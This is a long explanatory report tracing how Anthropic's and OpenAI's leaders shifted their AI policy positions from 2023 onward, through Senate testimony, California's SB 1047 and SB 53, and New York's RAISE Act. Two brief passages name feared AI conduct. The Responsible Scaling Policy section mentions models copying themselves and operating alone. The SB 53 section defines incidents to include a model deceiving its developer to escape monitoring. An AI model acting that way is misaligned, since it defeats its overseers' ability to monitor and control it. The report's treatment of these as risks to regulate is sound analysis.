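# How leaders of safety-founded AI companies changed their policy positions, 2023 to 2025

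## Which AI companies were founded on safety, and what did they ask of governments in 2023?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American companies that build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Both are safety-founded companies, meaning their founders gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for starting them. In 2023 their chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, testified before the US Senate and asked for binding rules on their industry. Over the next two years both companies took positions that critics found hard to reconcile with that request, and people still disagree about whether money, tactics or a real change of mind explains it.

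### The founding claims

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from donors (OpenAI, 2015). It aimed to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that human-level AI might greatly help or greatly damage society, and that the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The announcement said little about safety. *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both reproduced a sentence about spreading AI as widely "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

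OpenAI made a much firmer commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and "close" as, typically, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also said that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise to assist other projects, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as proof that the company had the right incentives.

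Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found no mention of safety in the 2024 version of OpenAI's official mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the company's restructuring into a for-profit business. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI also dropped its promise to step aside.

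Amodei worked at OpenAI in its early years, then left with several colleagues and set up Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, the model that first showed how much scale alone could improve a language system. Their reasons for leaving are less clear than the usual account suggests. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley told Amodei that Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI had reportedly driven him out and invited him to comment, but the conversation moved on without an answer, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Amodei did confirm Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, which came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing.

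Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) makes the case for the company's existence. Because models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, the essay treats human-level AI within a decade as a serious possibility, with a chance above 10 percent. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably. Anthropic argues that a laboratory concerned with safety has to build the largest models itself, because research on this problem needs them. The worst failures may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods do not work at all on small models, and researchers have to see how each method holds up as models grow. Anthropic also argues that if large models do turn out to be dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence.

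Anthropic admitted that this was a "difficult trade-off", since safety research of this kind could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until the gap with rival products had narrowed. The essay also describes three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but hard work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much cleverer than its makers, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions stop the technology. The company committed to acting as if the pessimistic world might be real until it had good evidence otherwise.

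In the reading notes *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses incentives. Matuschak argues that founders, funders and employees would all face great pressure to go faster, and that a claim that they will resist it needs a long justification. The objection is persuasive because the essay mentions competitive races between companies as a danger to the world, but hardly as a danger to Anthropic's own judgement. *What could be more topical on the EAF* takes the objection further.

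That post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and later released frontier models without acknowledging a change. The March 2023 essay contains no such promise and says only that the company must make every effort not to hasten dangerous deployments.

This report includes two rivals for comparison, DeepMind and xAI, which have weaker claims to being founded on safety. DeepMind's founders spoke early about the dangers of advanced AI, but they started the London laboratory to build general intelligence, and Google has owned it since 2014. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after years of publicly warning about AI, but he presented it mainly as an attempt to understand the universe.

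### What Amodei asked the Senate for

Amodei testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. That morning, Axios (2023) described his company as having a reputation for releasing products slowly and carefully. Altman had told the same senators in May that the government should consider licensing or registration. *AI labs statements on governance* reproduces his testimony.

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Models at the time could supply some of the steps missing from textbooks and Google, but unreliably. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, warned of a "substantial risk" that models would supply all of these steps within two to three years if progress continued. He made three recommendations to address this risk.

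Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the models stored on company servers. He said developers such as Anthropic "should have to comply" with strict cybersecurity standards. When Hawley asked about banning Chinese components, Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about American products ending up in the wrong places. He also tied this recommendation to the next one, saying that a secure lead over adversaries would give the US "breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly.

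The second was a testing and auditing regime. New models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release, with priority given to national security risks. In his spoken statement he said that outside parties and government security experts should run some of the tests. He compared models to cars and aeroplanes, and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, which "may be a necessary outcome". Under questioning he also supported a duty to report incidents and a way to recall models that passed their tests but later proved unsafe.

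The third was funding for the science of measurement, chiefly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Testers could not yet find everything a model could do without releasing it widely. Amodei told the senators that the whole system would be "a rubber stamp" without good measurement.

Amodei wanted binding tests within about two to three years, with the science behind them developed in the meantime. His written testimony is somewhat ambiguous about whether the tests should wait for the science. In it he wrote that models "should have to" pass the tests, that legislation "could" make them mandatory, and that the science was in its infancy. But he proposed funding the research alongside the tests and never made it a condition for them. He was clearer at the hearing. When Hawley asked what Congress should do right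 now, Amodei chose testing and auditing. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran it, but he said "it has to happen fast" and named 2025 or 2026 as the target, with some chance that 2024 would be necessary. He did not say what Congress should do if the science was still poor by then.

A month earlier, Anthropic had proposed a more gradual version of these requests to a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) asks for compulsory disclosure of test methods and results in the near term. It also asks for compulsory red teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) by outsiders before release, but only once good outside testers are in place. Tests against a risk threshold would become compulsory once researchers had worked out the threshold, and a model that exceeded it without adequate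 safeguards would not be released. Developers would confidentially register very large training runs with the government, starting at about 10^26 calculations. The comment also warns policymakers against "static standards" and describes near-term testing more as joint research between auditors and companies than as a compliance exercise. The Senate testimony lacks this caution, which Anthropic expressed before it had any particular bill to oppose.

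### Five levels of legal obligation

Proposals to regulate AI developers differ mostly in how early and how forcefully the state steps in. Five levels cover the range:

1. **Voluntary promises.** Seven companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models for safety, and no court could hold them to it.
2. **Published plans.** A law makes each developer publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but leaves the contents to the company.
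3. **Liability after harm.** A model contributes to a catastrophe, the developer's precautions fell short of good practice, and the developer has to pay part of the damages.
4. **Compulsory outside tests or audits.** A developer must let independent experts attack its model before release, whether it wants to or not.
5. **Government power to block a release.** A regulator can keep a model off the market if it fails its tests, as with an aircraft that fails certification.

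Lawyers and lobbyists call the second level a transparency rule. The levels are only roughly in order, since a ruinous lawsuit under level three could cost a company far more than an audit under level four. The main dividing line is often pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders for unsafe practices before any damage has happened. In a letter to the California legislature, Anthropic (2024) proposed limiting such enforcement mostly to whether companies are honest about their published plans, and relying on liability for the rest.

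Much of the later dispute took place in the states. In California, a member introduces a bill in the Assembly or the Senate, committees amend it, and the full house votes. The other house then repeats the process, and both must agree on one text. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Companies lobby at every stage, often in letters telling a committee chair that they support a bill, oppose it, or would support it with specified changes.

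Congress can pass a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. A national law that sets a floor lets states add stricter rules, but one that sets a ceiling does not, so a weak ceiling can leave the public with less protection than it had before. The federal government can also use export controls to restrict what companies sell abroad. Since October 2022, the US has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China.

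### Where Anthropic stood at the end of 2023

By then Anthropic had also bound itself to its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Before training one, Anthropic would need security good enough to stop most thieves other than governments. Before releasing one, it would need world-class experts to try and fail to get dangerous help from it.

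Anthropic promised to test for these abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and also every three months. If a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, the company would pause training, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. These commitments were strict, but only Anthropic could enforce them. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. One clause also allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

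Legally, the RSP belongs on the first of the five levels, but Anthropic wanted to go further. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* urged all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. Amodei (2023) told the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 November that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

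On the second level, Anthropic had published its own plan and wanted the law to compel disclosure of test results, though it would have let companies keep sensitive details from the public. It was least supportive of the third. In its June comment to the federal agency, it opposed putting all liability on developers but said "carefully tailored" penalties for failing to test and disclose might help. It clearly supported the fourth, once enough competent outside testers existed. It had also endorsed the fifth when Amodei told the Senate that models should have to pass their tests before reaching the public "at all". In his November speech, he asked governments for "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". This time he gave no date and did not mention keeping failed models off the market, but he withdrew neither request.

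## What did Anthropic and the other developers do about California's SB 1047?

The first serious attempt in the United States to turn requests like these into law was a California bill, Senate Bill 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), no other state measure on AI had caused as much discussion and controversy. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide on the bill, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and Elon Musk backed it. Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but had not asked him to sign it.

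### The bill in July 2024

SB 1047 put duties on developers of "covered models". The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined these as models that took more than 10^26 calculations, and more than $100 million of computing power, to train. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, noted that no known model had yet used that much. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested the same threshold of 10^26 calculations for registering training runs with the federal government.

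Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing the model and preventing catastrophe. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also had to list the tests and results that would justify this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too.

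The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amodei had asked the Senate for something similar in 2023, but under the bill the developer would make the first judgement of the risk and no regulator had to approve the release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime, and called the duties "not onerous" because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

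The bill's enforcement provisions were stricter. A new Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Government Operations Agency, would issue guidance and standards and review each developer's yearly certificate of compliance, which a senior officer had to sign under penalty of perjury. From 2028, an outside auditor would check each developer every year. From 2026, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence, even if no one had been harmed. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat.

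The bill protected employees who reported violations to the state, as well as those who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm when their employer had broken no law. It also required cloud providers to run "know your customer" checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Providers had to identify the customer, assess what the customer planned to train, keep records for seven years, and be able to switch the machines off.

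### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic sent its requests to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee the bill had to clear. The subject line read "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", but the company wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form. It did accept the bill's premise, writing that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk and that regulation had to supply them.

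Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, which it thought premature because nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting. They still found many ambiguities when they first applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic argued that state agencies with no experience of building frontier models could easily prescribe the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them.

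Anthropic proposed a "deterrence" model instead. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety and security protocol (SSP), but the state would not dictate or enforce its contents. If an SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Companies that doubted the danger could skip the precautions, but they would risk being held liable. Anthropic wrote that courts do not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans because the maker cannot prevent them, whereas an AI developer can train its product to refuse.

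The proposal has two weaknesses. First, it would judge liability against best practice, which Anthropic argued does not exist yet. Anthropic's answer was that best practice would emerge as companies experimented. Second, and more seriously, liability deters a company only if it expects to survive and pay. A disaster with mass casualties could cost more than the developer is worth, and in that case the threat of a larger bill would add no deterrence. Anthropic did not address this in the letter. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, told Vox that the proposal was like banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials.

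Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was also a noticeable change from 2023, when it had been wary of liability and had favoured mandatory testing. It now wanted the bill to rely mainly on liability and asked the state not to regulate the content of safety plans, though its earlier warning against "static standards" was consistent with this.

The changes listed in Anthropic's letter would have let the state act before harm occurred if a developer failed to write, publish or implement an SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also did not oppose requiring companies to have SSPs. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who has written at length against Anthropic's leadership, therefore goes too far when he says the company opposed both that requirement and all pre-harm enforcement. He also alleges that Anthropic's leaders at first discouraged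 staff from supporting any state law, and softened only after employees objected.

Tegmark also said Anthropic had written amendments that touched the remit of every committee in California's legislature. Because the committees divide bills by subject, he said, this would give each of them another chance to kill the bill. He called it "a cynical procedural move" from Big Tech's playbook. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the content of the amendments but did not address the procedural charge, saying that the bill as it stood might weaken the US lead in AI and that the company wanted to focus it on frontier models and drop rules too rigid for a fast-changing field.

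Later events do not support the charge. Most of Anthropic's requests were to delete or narrow existing provisions, and after Wiener accepted many of them in mid-August, both houses passed the bill within two weeks. These events are only weak evidence of what Anthropic intended, and the company promised support only if the legislature made every change. If it made only some of them, Anthropic wrote, the company "may or may not support the bill".

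Wiener told Lovely that he welcomed the "bulk" of the proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs. A researcher at a top AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed broadly in favour of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, goes through them point by point. The amendments changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Under the first standard, a developer needed good grounds for believing its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, though the July text did not require certainty. The new standard depended instead on the developer's conduct, specifically whether it had taken the precautions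 that a reasonable person would have taken. Courts use that test in ordinary negligence cases, and a developer that had been careful could rely on it even if its model caused harm.

The attorney general's powers under the bill also changed. In the July version, court orders required harm but fines did not. In the text that the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, fines against developers required harm or an imminent threat, and court orders no longer did. thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that if a careless developer had caused no critical harm, "there's only injunctive relief". Calvin pointed out that Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would still be hard to get.

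Wiener gave up more on fines than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state punish a company for lying about its SSP before anything went wrong. Under the final text, a developer whose lie had not harmed or endangered anyone would not face the main civil penalty, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an order or damages.

Some changes instead expanded oversight. The final bill moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026. It also required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors, though these were not due until January 2027, a year after the first audits. The board overseeing the agency's work grew from five members to nine.

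Anthropic had asked for six main changes and nine minor ones. In the order of its letter, they fared as follows:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Limited fines to harm or imminent threat, but allowed court orders for any violation | Partly |
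| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Added it, with three related factors | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold for covered models | Abolished the Division, but kept the board and gave the agency power over guidance and audits as well | Partly |
| Delete the rule on uniform pricing for models and computing power | Deleted it | Yes |
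| Delete customer checks by cloud providers | Kept them | No |
| Narrow whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the SSP | Still covered any unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Dropped the demand before training, but required replicable records before release | Partly |
| Remove a possible bar on outside testing of untested models | Exempted use of a model for reasonable evaluation | Yes |
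| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Replaced the sworn certificate with a statement of compliance | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence work from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all clause | Exempted only strict conflicts with federal contracts, and kept the catch-all | Partly |
| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the Division | Required publication, with full access for the attorney general | Yes |
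| Remove whistleblower duties on contractors | Spared contractors the notices and internal reporting systems, but still banned retaliation | Partly |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Adopted the $10 million floor without the 10 percent | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | Stopped naming deletion, but did not adopt the alternative | Partly |
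| Extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | Kept 72 hours | No |

The amended bill met five of Anthropic's 15 requests, partly met seven and did not meet three. If each partly met request counts as half, the total is 8.5 out of 15, which roughly matches Anthropic's own description of the bill as "halfway".

Samin's count is much more favourable to the bill. He lists five requests as met, three as partly met, and only the one on the reporting deadline as refused. That cannot be right for the whole letter, because the legislature kept the customer checks, which Samin says Anthropic opposed on behalf of Amazon, its investor and cloud supplier. He may have counted only the nine minor requests and left out the six main ones. His total is also nine, and the minor requests give exactly his result if the changes on fine-tuning and deletion count as fully met.

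Samin has a better case here, because some requests mattered more than others. Anthropic cared most about stopping the state from fining companies over the content of their safety plans when nothing had gone wrong. It got nearly everything it wanted on that issue, and it also got the Frontier Model Division removed. Its central complaint still applied to the power to seek injunctions and to an audit regime that might turn out badly. "Halfway" fairly describes the list as a whole but understates how far Wiener had moved on the main issue.

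### Anthropic's letter of 21 August

In a letter to Newsom signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It listed three benefits. Companies would have to adopt safety and security protocols and be honest about them, which mattered because some had no such plan and others had been vague about theirs. Developers would share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, which would give them a reason to make the plans work. They would also have to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in building stronger models.

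Anthropic said that companies like itself could manage SB 1047's compliance burden and accepted that the bill largely spared smaller ones. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years. It wrote that the federal government might in principle handle such risks best, but that Congress probably would not act in time.

Anthropic still worried about how the state would use its powers. Auditors would have to measure compliance with everything in the bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care, under rules from an agency that also issued guidance on SSPs. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not bring back pre-harm enforcement indirectly, but the wording left this uncertain. The company called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". It recommended "very adaptable regulation" for the time being and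 said prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. It also criticised the bill's supporters for realising too late how much opposition burdensome side provisions would create.

People have disagreed ever since about whether Anthropic's letter to the governor supported the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) treated it as support, and many people who followed the debate remember Anthropic as a supporter. Samin argues that the letter did not support the bill. Letters to a Californian governor state their position in the subject line so that staff can sort them, but this one read only "SB 1047 (Wiener)". Anthropic knew the convention because it had followed it in July. Samin suspects the ambiguity was useful because the company could tell its staff that it had backed the bill and its investors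 that it had not.

Samin is right about the letter's form. The subject line matters little by itself, but Anthropic didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill in the body of the letter either. It offered the pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision". This did not break its July promise, which depended on getting every amendment. Samin's theory about the motive is speculation. Even he accepts that the letter did more good than silence would have done, since it undercut the claim that the bill would ruin the industry. The letter is best described as a favourable assessment that stopped short of an endorsement. That was a surprisingly weak conclusion for a company that thought serious misuse might be a year away and doubted that Congress would act.

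### OpenAI, Musk, the employees and the investors

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day, with "OPPOSE" in the subject line. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which the federal government had the expertise to handle. It said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the US against China, and that companies and engineers might leave California. It thought states could usefully deal with deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centres and power plants.

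The two letters differ most sharply on Congress. OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported. By OpenAI's description, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research resources, and one would train AI workers. None would require developers to do anything about safety. OpenAI was asking California to leave safety requirements to Congress, although its own evidence indicated that Congress was not close to passing any.

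Wiener replied that day, in a statement archived by Longterm Wiki, that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. This is nearly true, since OpenAI did mention the SSPs and the enforcement powers of the attorney general and the board, but objected to a state being in charge of them. The threat of an exodus was also weak because, as Lovely pointed out, the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving the head office would not have helped. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had written their own letter attacking the company's position.

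Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Microsoft was officially neutral and preferred a national law. The trade group TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lobbied against the bill while Anthropic was negotiating improvements to it.

Musk supported the bill, although his own company, xAI, would have had to comply with it. On 26 August he posted on X that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill, adding that he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. His short post didn't discuss any of the bill's provisions, but it supported the bill more clearly than anything Anthropic published. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign. They wrote that their employers could feasibly test the most powerful models for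 severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. Those who still worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their own company.

The fiercest opposition came from investors, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely compared the firm's claims with the bill's text. Its partners wrote that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm", but the July version of the bill stated explicitly that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. The firm also presented itself as the defender of "little tech", although the bill did not apply to a company until it spent $100 million on training a single model. Lovely added that the firm had a stake in OpenAI and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

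On one point, the critics had a slightly stronger case than Lovely allows. They said the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. Wiener had never meant it to apply to those copies, and the Assembly committee read the bill his way. But the July definition of a full shutdown referred to "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it. The final version removed the ambiguity by adding the words "controlled by a developer". By then the claim had spread well beyond a16z. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had also opposed the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* asked for a veto.

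### The veto

Ghaffary (2024) reported that the Assembly approved the bill on 28 August by 41 votes to 9. The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's main complaint in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used. It would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, but exempt small ones that made critical decisions with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were being used. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and did not rule out a California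 law if Congress failed to pass one.

The argument about size is odd because the threshold protected start-ups, and the claim that the bill would ruin them had driven much of the opposition. A bill that also covered small models would have met far more resistance. thezvi, who had supported the bill, answered that its safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

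Anthropic's defenders say that the original, stronger bill could not have become law and that Anthropic tried to turn it into one that could. The veto weakens that defence but does not refute it. Newsom objected to the bill's threshold, which Anthropic had accepted in July and defended in August. His stated reasons did not concern the Frontier Model Division, perjury, fines before harm had occurred or the other provisions Anthropic had worked to remove, so granting all fifteen of its requests would not have met his objection. A firm endorsement from a leading developer might have given him political cover to sign, but there is no way to know. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help the state draw up better rules. The group included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had written in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Her start-up's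 backers included a16z.

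## How did Anthropic move from mandatory testing to transparency rules and back?

In July 2023 Amodei asked for a law that would require outsiders to help test frontier models and block the release of any model that failed. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a law that didn't require outside tests or make release depend on passing them. Nine months later Amodei asked for both requirements again. The table places each position on the five levels of obligation: voluntary promises (1), published plans (2), liability after harm (3), compulsory outside tests or audits (4) and government power to block a release (5).

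| Date | Occasion | What Anthropic asked for or accepted | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senate testimony | Compulsory tests, some by outsiders, that a model must pass before release | 4 and 5 |
| November 2023 | Speech at the AI Safety Summit | Testing and auditing with government oversight | 4 |
| July 2024 | Letter on SB 1047 | Published plans, with liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | 2 and 3 |
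| August 2024 | Letter to Newsom | A favourable view of a bill with plans, liability and yearly audits, but no request to sign it | 2 and 3, with doubts about 4 |
| July 2025 | European code of practice | Safety plans and, in most cases, outside evaluation | 2 and 4, in Europe only |
| September 2025 | Endorsement of SB 53 | Published plans and incident reports | 2 |
| December 2025 | Support for New York's amended RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 2 |
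| June 2026 | Essay and policy framework | Compulsory outside evaluation, and some power to block or deter a release | 4, and a qualified 5 |
| September 2026 | First essay on pacing | Outside evaluators working inside every frontier company | 4 |
| October 2026 | Leaked draft of a federal bill | Evaluators who certify themselves, and blocking only by court order | Weak forms of 4 and 5 |
| November 2026 | Second essay on pacing | Licensed testers, and power to block training as well as release | 4 and 5 |
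| December 2026 | Amodei's post on X | The November measures again | 4 and 5 |

### California's SB 53

The experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published their report in June 2025. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the near-term priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

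SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan covers how they test for dangerous abilities, what they do about them, how they protect their models from theft and how they use outside testers. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report confidentially to the state on the risks of models they use only internally. A developer below the revenue threshold has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

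California does not set a standard for any of this. The committee's staff wrote that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks, so a company that made little use of outside testers could apparently comply by saying so.

All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Staff who work on such risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general, even if their employer has broken no rule.

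SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53, which has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no yearly outside audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature deleted them to address opponents' concerns. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

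Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after these amendments were complete. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law, but that the development of powerful AI would continue whether or not Washington agreed on one. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that several leading developers already published safety plans, but that competition might tempt them to cut back and a legal duty would prevent this.

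This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but it does not show that disclosure is enough, because a company can describe a weak plan accurately and follow it fully. Anthropic listed three ways to strengthen the law later but did not ask for the audits to be restored. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules.

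SB 53 also resembles the "deterrence" model that Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. But SB 53 leaves out the liability that was meant to offset the proposal's leniency by giving companies a reason to write good plans.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). On 19 December, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

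Amodei later denied that Anthropic had settled for a weak law. In a December 2026 post on X, he wrote that Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that Wiener then had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) translated the post in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei did not say what the stronger draft contained. His claim that Wiener had to compromise is plausible, because CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. But in September 2025 Anthropic had presented disclosure as an improvement on SB 1047's approach and did not suggest that it had wanted much more.

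### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which required large developers to write and publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it also prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

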